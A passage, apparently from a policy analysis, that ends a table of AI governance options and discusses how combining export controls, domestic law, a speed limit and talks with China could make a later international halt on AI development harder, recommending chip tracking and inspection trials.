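| Strengthen defences | Protection from models already in public hands | Little, unless governments use it as an excuse to delay | Compatible |

Governments can combine several of these proposals. Amodei, for example, wants export controls, domestic law, a speed limit and talks with China. This combination could make a later halt harder, because export controls give Beijing a reason to build more of its own chip factories and the speed limit still lets models improve. A treaty signed after several more generations of models would have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it. Governments that want to keep a halt possible would therefore have to start tracking chips and testing inspections while these measures were in force.
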